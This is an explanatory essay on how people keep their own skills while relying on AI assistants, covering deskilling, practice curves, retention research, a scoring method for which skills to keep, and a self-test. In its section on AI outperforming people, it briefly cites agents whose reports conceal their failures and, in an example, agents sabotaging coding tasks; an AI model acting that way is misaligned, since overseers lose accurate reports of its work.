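# Keeping Your Own Skills While Working with AI Assistants

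## What unaided skill is and how practice builds it

People who have AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write code, draft text or work through problems get less practice at doing these things themselves. Suppose a programmer builds a shop's checkout page by describing what she wants to a coding assistant, which writes the code. She tries the page in a browser, and it works. A week later, some customers complain that the shop charged them twice, and the assistant is offline. She opens the file, can't tell which part sends the charge, and waits for the assistant to come back online.

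Outages like this happen, sometimes to several companies at once. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults on 3 September 2026, as Lyon reported in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (2026). Hundreds of users also complained of a problem with Gemini, but Google's status page listed none. On 29 September, an outage affected only Anthropic's services, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), a report on the company's Claude Status page, the errors began at 14:00 UTC and most services were working again by 14:59.

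Most work can wait an hour, so outages alone are a fairly weak reason to keep a skill. A better reason is that the programmer needs much the same skill to judge what the assistant writes. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport quotes an engineer who had never before had such quality problems. The agent's code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot. Careful review would catch them, but the engineer said that understanding code you didn't write is "famously hard" and that review is easy to skip when everyone is trying to go faster. The engineer now programs largely by hand and uses language models only for narrow or annoying tasks. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how common the problem is.

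### Terms for what a person can do

*Unaided skill* is what a person can do with no AI assistant available. *Assisted performance* is how well they do a task when one is available. The programmer's assisted performance on the checkout page was good, but she had almost no unaided skill at repairing it, and her employer could not have known this from looking at the working page.

She built the page by *cognitive offloading*, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. People also offload when they write a shopping list or use a calculator, and they usually don't mind, because they don't care about being good at remembering groceries. She asked for the finished solution rather than a hint or an explanation, which is a form of offloading called *answer offloading*.

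Her trouble could have arisen in two ways. Perhaps she wrote payment code for ten years, then let the assistant take over and lost the skill. This is *deskilling*, losing a skill because a tool now does the work. Or perhaps she learned to program with an assistant from her first week and never wrote payment code herself. This is *never-skilling*, failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. The two look the same on the day of the outage, but the difference determines whether she needs a refresher or a full course.

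In *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, developers who use AI at work told 404 Media that they felt they were de-skilling themselves and losing their ability to do their jobs as well as before. They spoke anonymously and nobody tested them, so their reports are a reason to measure unaided skill but can't replace the measurement.

### From rules to fluent skill

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of knowledge in a skill. *Declarative* knowledge consists of facts and rules that a person can state. *Procedural* knowledge is knowing how to perform the task, often without being able to say much about it. For example, a driving student can recite the order of clutch, gear and accelerator and still stall the car. An experienced driver can change gear while talking, but may have to stop and think to explain how.

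The same goes for reading an error report. A beginner learning to program in Python learns the rule that the last line names the error and the lines above it trace the path through the code. At first she has to recall this each time, find the last line, look up what the error means, and work back to the part of the code she wrote. After a few dozen crashes she looks straight at the right line. The steps have merged and no longer take up the attention she needs for the bug.

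The ACT* theory, set out in Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), is an influential account of how practice builds skill. Its central concept is the production rule, which pairs a condition with an action: *if* the program has crashed and the error names a missing file, *then* check the path that the code uses to open it. Each rule also has a strength, which Anderson uses to explain why people get better at solving problems with practice and why the same person's performance varies from day to day.

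If this picture is roughly right, it matters which part of the work goes to the assistant. Reading a clear explanation of an error builds declarative knowledge, and may build a lot of it quickly. But someone who pastes the error into a chat window and pastes the fix back into the file has encountered the condition without carrying out the action, so they haven't strengthened the pairing by using it.

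### Two meanings of "top-down"

The driving student began with rules and turned them into skill, but people also learn in the other direction. Children speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them grammar. Cognitive scientists have names for both routes. In *top-down learning*, as Sun defines it in *Bottom-Up Learning and Top-Down Learning* (2012), a person learns explicit knowledge first and then absorbs it into an implicit form. In *bottom-up learning* the person acquires implicit knowledge first and extracts explicit knowledge from it. (Explicit and implicit line up roughly, though not perfectly, with declarative and procedural.)

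Programmers and writers on internet forums use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently. Their top-down learner starts by using a whole, complicated thing, runs into behavior that makes no sense, and looks inside to find which part is responsible. Their bottom-up learner studies the smallest parts first and assembles them, step by step, into something useful. People who like the top-down approach say that it gives them a motive for learning each part, and many of them grant that the bottom-up approach gives a more complete understanding.

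Forum users and Sun use "top-down" in nearly opposite ways. On forums, someone who takes a working web application, changes it until it breaks, and only then reads about databases is learning top-down. In Sun's terms, that person is closer to learning bottom-up, because the doing came before the rules. A reader who takes evidence for "top-down learning" in a psychology journal as support for starting with a big project therefore has it roughly backwards.

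The following sections use *top-down learning* and *bottom-up learning* in their cognitive-science sense. In top-down learning, people first learn rules and explanations, then turn them into skill through practice. In bottom-up learning, they first build skill by doing, then draw explicit understanding from it. Starting with a whole working project and studying its parts as needed has a separate name, *project-first learning*.

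### How much each round of practice is worth

Whichever route a person takes, the early rounds of practice usually bring large gains and the later ones bring less and less. The best-known formula for this is the power law of practice:

T = T1 × n^(−b)

T is the time attempt number n takes, T1 is the time the first attempt takes, and b sets how steeply the time falls. Suppose the programmer's first repair of a certain kind takes her 60 minutes and b is 0.32, an illustrative value chosen to give a round result. Two to the power of −0.32 is about 0.80, so each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about 20%.

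| Repairs done by hand | Time for the latest one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 48 minutes |
| 4 | 38.5 minutes |
| 8 | 31 minutes |
| 16 | 25 minutes |

Suppose sixteen such repairs come up in a year and the assistant does twelve of them. If she learns nothing from those twelve, n is only 4, and her unaided time is about 38 minutes instead of the 25 it could have been if she had done all sixteen.

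That is a real loss, but she has still saved time overall. Doing the twelve repairs by hand would have taken her nearly six hours. She will now take roughly 12 minutes longer on the next unaided repair and less extra time on each one after that, and these extra minutes will never add up to six hours, however many repairs she does. (This ignores forgetting and the time she spends instructing the assistant and checking its work.) So lost time alone is a weak argument for unaided practice. The argument has to rest on cases where slowness comes at a bad moment, where she can't finish the repair at all, or where she can't tell that the assistant's repair is wrong.

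The assumption that the twelve assisted repairs teach her nothing is an extreme case. She might read the assistant's fixes, question them and remember some. If the explanations are good, assisted work could even teach her more than struggling alone. The results of experiments on this question depend a good deal on how people use the assistant.

The formula is also disputed. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how the power curve gained and then lost support. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 data sets, averaged each one over its participants, and found that a power curve fit better than an exponential curve in every case. The averaging was the problem. Everyone improves early in practice, but later only the slow learners are still improving, so the average of many exponential curves can look like a power curve even if no single person's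 does. When Andrew Heathcote and two colleagues fitted each person separately in 2000, across 17 data sets, the exponential curve fit better for most people and conditions.

An exponential learner closes, with each attempt, a constant share of the gap between her present time and the best time she could ever reach. For a power-law learner, that share shrinks as practice goes on. Researchers normally add a floor to both curves for the best possible time. The simple formula above leaves it out, which is harmless over sixteen repairs, but with enough practice her predicted time for fixing the page would approach zero.

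The example changes if the programmer's repair times follow an exponential curve with a floor of 20 minutes and the same endpoints, 60 minutes on the first repair and 25 on the sixteenth. Her fourth repair then takes about 46 minutes instead of 38, because less of the improvement comes in the first few attempts. By stopping after four repairs, she would miss more improvement than the power law suggests.

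A slow start would make it even worse, and Evans and colleagues found signs of one. They reanalyzed the same 17 experiments, added another, and allowed for an initial period in which people barely improve. In a clear majority of the tasks, the best fit was a "delayed exponential", in which improvement is slow, then fast, then slow again. One explanation is that people change methods partway through. For example, people who have to check whether F + 9 = O start by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions, they remember the answer and respond faster.

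Most of these experiments timed responses in small laboratory tasks such as mental arithmetic and memory search. Hour-long repairs, each a little different from the last, are unlikely to follow any of the curves closely. The general shape probably still applies, but the specific times are not a reliable guide.

### When good practice hides poor learning

These curves track how well a person does during practice, which is an unreliable sign of learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference. It defines *performance* as what an observer can measure during training or right after it, and *learning* as the relatively permanent change that lets a person still do the task later or in a new setting.

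The experiment in their review that most resembles working with an assistant dates from 1968. Participants practiced following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them and some without. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Later experiments with levers and two-handed arm movements showed the same reversal. Guiding someone's hand differs from writing their code, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that help can raise performance and lower learning at the same time.

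People can also learn more than their performance shows. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without any reward and seemed to make little progress. When food appeared in the goal box on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start. They had been learning the maze during the unrewarded days. Likewise, a person who struggles through an unaided session and feels that it went badly may have learned more than the session showed.

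Two ways of practicing do especially well on delayed tests. One is *retrieval practice*, which means recalling or producing an answer from memory before looking at it. In one experiment, people read short passages and then either reread them or wrote down what they could remember, with no feedback. The rereaders recalled more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves recalled more after two days and after a week, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the passage on their first attempt and never saw the rest again.

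*Spacing* means spreading practice over several sessions instead of doing it all in one. In one study, high school students learned French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. Both groups scored nearly the same on a test right after their last session, but a week later the students who had spaced their practice remembered more.

The size of such advantages varies. In a 1978 word-list experiment, repeated study scored 50% and repeated testing 28% after five minutes, but two days later testing was ahead by only 25% to 23%. Because experiments use different scales, researchers often convert their results into an *effect size*, written d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out individual scores are. If the groups average 75 and 70 points and the standard deviation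 is 10, d is 0.5. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the average member of the better group would outscore about 69% of the other group.

Learners tend not to notice any of this at the time. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates judged massed study more effective than spaced study, and in another, 64% of students said they don't go back to material once they feel they have mastered it. That feeling comes largely from how well practice is going, which for someone working with an assistant includes the assistant's work. The first survey also found that a course on cognition, or direct teaching about effective techniques, made students less likely to misjudge massed study.

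## Deciding which skills to keep

Nobody has enough time to practice every skill. Practicing six skills for an hour a week each takes about 300 hours a year, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Anyone who uses an assistant daily will therefore let some skills decline, whether or not they choose which ones.

There are four main reasons to keep a skill that an assistant could take over: someone may have to check or correct the assistant's work, the assistant may be unavailable, other skills may depend on this one, and the person may value having it.

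### Checking the assistant's work

The best-known argument about checking comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a plant leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that watching it doesn't exercise. A practiced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots, makes the process swing back and forth, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own mistakes caused the swings. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and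 that later operators would lack that practice. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Users have to approve an agent's actions, and after enough requests they stop paying close attention. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent people. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) observes that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

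Being skilled doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

On the other hand, checking often takes less skill than doing. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for overseers who have trained to detect AI failures without being experts in the task. A shop owner who can't program can still make a test purchase to see whether the new checkout page charges the card twice, but would probably not notice that the page stores card numbers without protection. A little skill therefore helps much more with errors that a person knows to look for than with other errors.

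### Working when the assistant is unavailable

The philosopher Andy Clark is known for arguing that tools can be part of a person's mind, but New Scientist reports that he worries people who rely on online services are vulnerable if power cuts or cyberattacks take those services away. People can also lose access on an ordinary day because of exam rules or confidentiality agreements.

Better tools can make this problem worse. Gan and Gan simulate an organization that uses an automated checker and decides how much checking practice its staff should keep, weighing the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors. With a fairly weak checker, the organization detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a much stronger checker, the organization detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it has no reason to keep its staff in practice,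 so it detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails.

These numbers come from assumed parameters. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. So letting the skill fade was a mistake only if errors during an outage are unusually frequent or harmful, or if the organization has to meet some minimum standard even then.

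People who plan to relearn a skill when they need it must rely on what they have retained until the training takes effect. If they lose 10% of the skill each period and training takes four periods to have any effect, they need 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level in the first period to still have that level in the fourth.

Often, though, people have other options. Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can be small or even zero if a second checker is available, outside experts can arrive in time, or the work can safely wait. So this reason is strong mainly for tasks that someone has to do on the spot.

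### Skills that other skills rest on

In *Outsourcing thinking*, the blogger Erik Johannes describes practicing jazz improvisation as a piano student and repeatedly producing the same few riffs. A tutor explained that good improvisers learn many existing tunes by heart and build new phrases out of the pieces. Erik Johannes thinks dull work often builds knowledge that more interesting work draws on in the same way. For example, a researcher who gives all project administration to a chatbot gains time for research but loses some of the knowledge needed to make high-level decisions about the project.

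It's hard to know how often a chore helps maintain another skill. Almost any chore could, so that possibility alone doesn't help in choosing which ones to keep. A more useful test is to name the skill that would suffer without the chore and explain how. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, offers plausible candidates for skills that everyone should keep: verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analyzing information.

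The order in which people learn and offload may matter too. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a person's competence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, with this equation:

rate of change of c = r(1 − x)(m − c) − μxc

Here x is the share of steps the person hands to the tool, r is how fast they learn, μ is how fast they lose skill, and m is the highest competence they can build while using the tool. If x stays fixed and r equals μ, competence settles at (1 − x)m, so someone who hands over three quarters of the steps ends up at a quarter of m.

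In the full model, the amount people hand over (x) rises once their competence drops below a threshold. This lowers their competence further, which creates a tipping point. The competence of someone who never learned the skill collapses once the tool's availability reaches about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained person's doesn't collapse until about 0.87. These numbers can't be converted into hours a week, but they are a reason to learn a skill before offloading it. Learning the skill first doesn't protect people when the tool hides how it works (a low m). Krakauer contrasts a map, which people can reconstruct in their heads, with satellite navigation, which only gives directions.

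### Skills people want to have

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Boredom may be part of the explanation, but skill also gave operators status and the knowledge that they could take over if they had to. Other people want a skill because they enjoy using it. Matuschak's examples in *What kinds of learning will be valuable* are dancing, playing the cello and solving crosswords.

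No experiment could show that someone is wrong to want to keep or give up a skill. But other people can't make that choice for them, which causes trouble at work. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, calls it "unlearning" when a person chooses to lose a skill that no longer has any value to them. If an employer automates part of someone's job without their consent, the worker may lose the same skill, but that isn't unlearning.

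### The case for letting go

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley argues against the idea that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that whatever a chatbot does leaves less for its user. Human research assistants do the tedious searching and leave their employers free to think about the results, which doesn't make the employers stupid. On this view, practicing a dull skill without help takes hours that could go to something more interesting or useful. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the related point that giving up a narrow technical skill may free people to develop better judgment.

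History gives this view a good deal of support. Plato objected to writing because it would weaken memory, and hardly anyone now thinks that literacy was a mistake. Calculators raised similar fears. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 classroom studies in 1986, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that calculators improved students' calculating and problem-solving skills.

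*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated that work with 53 later studies. In tests without calculators, students in every grade solved problems better if they had used calculators in class. Paper-and-pencil skills improved among low-ability students and average high school students. Calculator use neither helped nor hurt operational skills among average students in younger grades or high-ability students in any grade.

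These studies added calculators to traditional mathematics lessons, so the students still had teachers and, presumably, still did some arithmetic by hand. There was also too little data to tell whether students retained their skills over time or could apply them in new settings. The result is good evidence that a tool can be used alongside teaching without harm, but much weaker evidence about someone who stops practicing altogether.

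Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually used GPS had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Many people would still accept that in exchange for rarely getting lost, so the fact that a skill fades doesn't by itself mean it was worth practicing.

It is still unclear whether AI assistants will turn out more like calculators or more like GPS. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI differs from earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation, because it also takes over composing thoughts. Masley also makes exceptions, including work that builds tacit knowledge, experiences that are valuable in themselves, and vital problems where people don't fully trust whoever is helping. These are close to three of the four reasons above. Erik Johannes accepts Masley's list and disagrees mainly about how much of daily life falls under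 it.

### If AI does the task better

The strongest objection to keeping skills for checking AI's work is that the person may be worse at the task than the AI. In late 2023, experts with PhD-level training scored 65% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the best AI model scored 39%. Matuschak notes that by November 2025 the best model scored 92%. Experiments have also found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone, though most of these experiments used older and simpler systems. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, arguing that if engineers install a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, an operator who has to decide which of its decisions to accept has "an impossible task".

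A conscientious checker can add more errors than she removes when an assistant is already accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 derivations wrong. A researcher catches half of the errors, but she also "corrects" 3% of the right answers into wrong ones. She removes 10 errors and adds about 2, so checking is worthwhile. Now suppose a better assistant gets only 2 of 100 wrong. She removes 1 error and adds about 3, so the total rises from 2 to about 4. If p is the assistant's error rate, h the share of errors she catches and f the share of right answers she spoils, checking reduces errors only when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × f. With her values of h and f, checking stops reducing errors once the assistant's error rate falls below about 5.7%.

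She can avoid most of this by flagging a suspicious step and then running a test or getting a second opinion, instead of overruling the assistant directly. A false alarm then wastes time but needn't create an error. A second AI model could also flag suspicious steps, and might do it better than she does. But two checkers can miss the same error, for example if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

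Matuschak distinguishes tasks that have a right answer from tasks in which people often figure out what they want only by working on the problem. Translating code from one programming language to another is the first kind, so the need for human supervision disappears as models improve. Designing software and planning a city are the second kind, and even a more capable assistant can't look up a preference that its user hasn't formed yet.

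If AI eventually outperforms people at every task, checking for technical mistakes would mostly stop being a reason to keep a skill. People would still need to understand enough to say what they want and recognize whether they got it. They would also have some reason to check for dishonesty, since Mitchell and colleagues cite agents whose reports conceal their failures, and greater capability doesn't by itself make a system honest. But the wider the gap in ability, the less likely an unaided person is to catch a well-hidden problem.

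Even if AI assistants were brilliant, people would still have a reason to keep their own skills as long as the services could fail at a bad moment. Foundational skills would matter only as much as the skills built on them. Skills that people value for their own sake would be just as worth keeping. People still study chess, for example, although chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades.

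### Sorting the skills

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) gives an example of turning such reasons into a procedure. It scores job roles at a bank on four kinds of risk, including the loss of knowledge that is hard to write down, and rules out full automation for any role that scores 0.70 or more on any one of them. The paper describes the weights behind the scores as expert choices, and the scores an individual gives their own skills will be rougher still.

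A person can do something similar in an afternoon. First, list specific tasks, and split any task whose parts would score differently. Then give each one a score from 0 to 3 on four questions:

- **Error:** How bad would it be if a mistake in the assistant's work went unnoticed?
- **No tool:** How likely am I to need this skill when I have no assistant and can't wait?
- **Dependence:** How much do other skills that I want to keep rely on this one?
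- **Value:** How much would I mind losing it?

A skill goes under *keep* if it scores 3 on at least one of "no tool", "dependence" and "value", since those are reasons to be able to do the task yourself. Of the remaining skills, any that score 2 or 3 on "error" go under *keep enough to check*, and the rest go under *let go*. This rule keeps playing the cello, which might score 3 on "value" and 0 on everything else. Adding up the scores would be simpler, but it would discard that skill.

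To illustrate the method, here are made-up scores for an AI safety researcher who tests whether monitoring systems detect when a coding agent sabotages its task.

| Skill | Error | No tool | Dependence | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Keep |
| Reading code | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| Deriving a result | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep enough to check |
| Drafting prose | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep enough to check |
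| Recalling syntax | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Let go |
| Formatting references | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Let go |

She keeps designing experiments because a bad design could make a dangerous agent look safe, and because designing them is how she works out what she wants to know. She also keeps reading code, since otherwise she can't tell whether she ran the experiment she designed. The assistant is better at derivations than she is, so she only needs to follow the argument and test the result on a case whose answer she already knows. If she misremembers syntax, the program usually stops at once, so she rarely misses the mistake. She can give up formatting references without harm, but checking that a cited paper exists and supports the claim is a separate task. She would probably score that task 2 on error and keep enough skill to check the assistant's work.

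Three of the six results would change if a single score changed by one point, so those scores deserve the most thought. Reading code drops to "keep enough to check" if its dependence score falls to 2. Deriving a result moves up to "keep" if she decides that her experimental designs depend on it heavily, and drafting prose also moves up to "keep" if she finds that she develops her ideas by writing them down.

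The scores also depend on who assigns them. A student who is still learning to read code might give recalling syntax a 3 on dependence. A manager can score a team's tasks on the first three questions, but should ask the team about value. The manager might also find that the team needs only one person with a particular skill, as long as that person doesn't leave.

"Keep enough to check" makes sense only if her checks catch errors. If a colleague plants errors in a derivation and she misses most of them, she has to practice more or have someone else check. If the assistant improves until her corrections do more harm than good, she can stop practicing derivations despite their score of 3 on error, unless she wants to keep the skill for its own sake.

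## Testing what you can do without AI

The researcher in the last example plans to keep reading code and to stay good enough at derivations to check them. She may already have gotten worse at either, and she can't tell from her recent work because an assistant helped with it.

### Why good work and confidence prove little

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on every one. They answered 13.0 correctly on average, while people in an earlier study who worked on the same questions without help averaged 9.5. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so someone who simply copied its answers would have done slightly better than the typical participant. An assisted score of 13 is therefore very weak evidence of a person's own ability.

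Researchers can also mistake better performance for learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis of 69 studies that reported a large benefit for "student learning". Yan and colleagues think the reported benefit mostly reflected how well students did the task at the time, and they call for tests of what students retain and can apply elsewhere.

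Feeling confident in a skill is a poor substitute for testing it. *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* cites a meta-analysis of 55 studies in which people's ratings of their own ability had an average correlation of only 0.29 with their measured ability. Squaring that gives about 0.08, so self-ratings account for roughly 8% of the variation in measured ability.

### An experiment with logic puzzles

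Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on puzzles without help, offered most of them help, then tested everyone without help again. Each puzzle had six objects and five clues that together determined their order. People had two attempts at each puzzle and then saw the solution, so they could learn as they went.

The first phase lasted about eight minutes. In the 20-minute second phase, 42 people had no AI, 43 could buy hints for 0.1 points each, and 39 could buy them for 0.18 points each. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each hint, from a simulated AI that was always right, revealed the position of one randomly chosen object. The third phase repeated the conditions of the first.

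Wu and colleagues measured performance in correct objects per minute. The 75 people who never asked for a hint, including 33 who could have, improved from 2.03 in the first phase to 3.86 in the last. The 49 who asked finished at 3.42.

The researchers then fitted one regression to the whole group to predict each person's speed in the third phase from their speed in the second. On average, it overestimated AI users' speed by 0.22 correct objects per minute and underestimated non-users' by 0.15, a gap of 0.37, or about a tenth of the typical final speed. The errors in such a regression average out to zero, so overestimating one group means underestimating the other. A manager who judged people by their assisted work would misjudge them in the same way.

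It's less clear that the hints caused anyone to learn less. People chose whether to ask for them, and those who found the puzzles hard probably asked more often. They might have finished slower even without hints.

The researchers assigned the price of hints at random, but the results for price are weak. People with cheap hints requested 6.7 on average, compared with 3.3 for people with expensive hints. Those with cheap hints improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, less than the 1.66 for those with expensive hints and the 1.95 for those with no AI. The researchers used one-sided tests at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, both for the number of requests and for the difference in improvement between cheap hints and no AI. In a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference in improvement at least that large about one time in five.

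Final accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was in time. At the end, people who had cheap hints earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had worked without AI. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the difference lasted.

### Thinking before asking

Wu and colleagues also looked at when people asked for help. *Solo share* is the fraction of a person's time on a puzzle that comes before the first hint. Someone who works for 60 seconds, asks for a hint and finishes at 80 seconds has a solo share of 0.75. Someone who never asks has a solo share of 1.

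A fast finisher may have learned a lot or may have been good from the start. To separate the two, the researchers built a Bayesian model that treats accuracy and speed as noisy signs of an underlying ability. It estimates each person's ability before and after the AI phase, and relates the change to two things:

change in ability = a + b × starting ability + c × solo share + individual variation

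The estimate for c was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times at the end. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of hints, they found practically no relationship. So the number of requests may matter less than whether people think before making them.

This result is fairly fragile. The interval barely excludes zero, and it includes zero once the model also accounts for the price of hints. Since 75 of the 124 people had a solo share of exactly 1, the estimate depends heavily on the other 49, who again chose their own behavior. The model's estimates of how much each person had learned were also very uncertain, which is a reason to be cautious about judging yourself by a handful of tasks.

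### How people misjudge themselves

The people in the law school experiment thought they had answered 16.5 questions correctly, but they had answered 13.0. Using ChatGPT didn't raise their estimate of how they would have done without AI, which was 11.6 both before and after the session. That estimate was probably too high, since other people averaged 9.5. They also believed that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7, so they seem to have overrated the tool at least as much as themselves.

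In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people learned a concept with one of four chatbots. Users of the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and then scored 1.90 out of 3. The four groups' scores on this task didn't differ significantly, and everyone used AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have judged their understanding more accurately without it.

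Other results go the opposite way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had students study a topic with or without access to AI, then tested them without it a week later. Both groups guessed they had about 37% of the answers right, but the average was 51%. Students who had access to AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people who wrote with an AI became less confident in their own ability as they went along.

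Some people who use AI overestimate their skills and others underestimate them, often by so much that their estimates don't help them decide whether a skill needs practice.

Experienced people who work with AI may not notice their skills declining. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that someone who gives up a task knows they are out of practice, while a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant still sees successful operations every week. The surgeon may not consider how those operations would have gone without the assistant. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but the argument is plausible, and it's a reason to test skills that seem fine.

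### A test you can run yourself

The following test takes an afternoon to prepare and perhaps two hours to sit.

1. Take the first test before you start relying on an assistant for the skill. If you already rely on one, test yourself now, and remember that this score may be lower than what you could once do.
2. Ask someone to collect pairs of tasks that look equally hard. Toss a coin to decide which task in each pair goes into the first test, and leave the others unseen for the second. Repeating the same tasks would partly test your memory of the answers.
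3. Turn off every assistant, including code completion and AI answers in search results. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, warns that looking things up can make people feel they already knew them, although not every study has found this. Allow yourself a manual only if you would have it when the skill matters. If other people will rely on the result, someone should supervise, since participants in experiments have used AI despite instructions not to.
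4. Wait at least a week after studying or practicing the material, so that you measure what has stayed with you.
5. Include one problem of an unfamiliar kind, to see whether you can adapt a method as well as repeat it.
6. Include a piece of finished work in which someone has planted a convincing error, and mix it with a few correct pieces. In an experiment with 342 students, Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, found that those who used ChatGPT in the ordinary way accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. The correct pieces are there to catch false alarms.
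7. Write down the score you expect. Then have someone else mark your answers, or use a key that you fixed in advance. Record your times too, because a skill can become slower before it becomes less accurate.

For programming, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests tasks such as tracing what a piece of code does, finding a fault, explaining the code aloud, or changing it some time after writing it.

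### How much of a change is noise

Suppose the researcher tests her code reading in March and again in September, with ten matched tasks each time. These are her (invented) results:

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Matched tasks correct | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Score she expected | 8 | 8 |
| Typical time per task | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Unfamiliar problem | Solved | Not solved |
| Planted error | Found | Found |

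Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose tracking the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. Her score has dropped 20 percentage points in six months, or about 3.3 points a month. That rate may not continue, so it doesn't show that she will hardly be able to read code in two years.

But her score would vary even if her skill hadn't changed. Suppose she has a 70% chance of getting any task of this kind right in both March and September. The standard deviation of the difference between two ten-task scores is then √(2 × 10 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2 tasks. By chance, she would get at least two fewer tasks right in September about 23% of the time, and at least four fewer only about 4% of the time.

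Longer tests reduce the noise, but slowly. With the same 70% chance, 95% of purely random changes would be smaller than these:

| Tasks in each test | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 13 |

Someone who tests herself without AI on two dates would need about 40 tasks each time to distinguish a 20-percentage-point drop in her score from chance. Short tests also miss real losses. If her chance of getting a task right had fallen from 70% to 50%, two ten-task tests would show a drop of four or more correct answers only about a quarter of the time.

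Her times are more informative here. Suppose she was slower in September on nine of the ten pairs. If nothing had changed, she would be slower on at least nine pairs only about 1% of the time, because a coin toss decided which task went into which test. So she really was slower, but perhaps because she had slept badly. Adding tasks to the same sitting wouldn't correct for a bad night, so it's better to spread each test over two or three days.

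The unfamiliar problem and the planted error each give a single yes-or-no result, which is too little to show a trend. One result can still reveal a gap worth looking into, and several tests together give more evidence.

A two-task drop together with slower times is enough reason for her to practice and test again, even if it doesn't prove a decline. Practice takes only a few hours, and failing to notice sabotage in an agent's code could do serious harm. A manager deciding whether to take someone off a job should want much stronger evidence.

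### What a low score means

A low score may come from losing a skill (deskilling), never having learned it (never-skilling), or the temporary inconvenience of working without familiar tools. Three questions help tell these causes apart.

A baseline score is the best evidence of whether you could do a task before you had an assistant. If you don't have one, you can look for old work that you did alone and try to explain it. If you never did such work alone, you probably never developed the skill, which is known as never-skilling.

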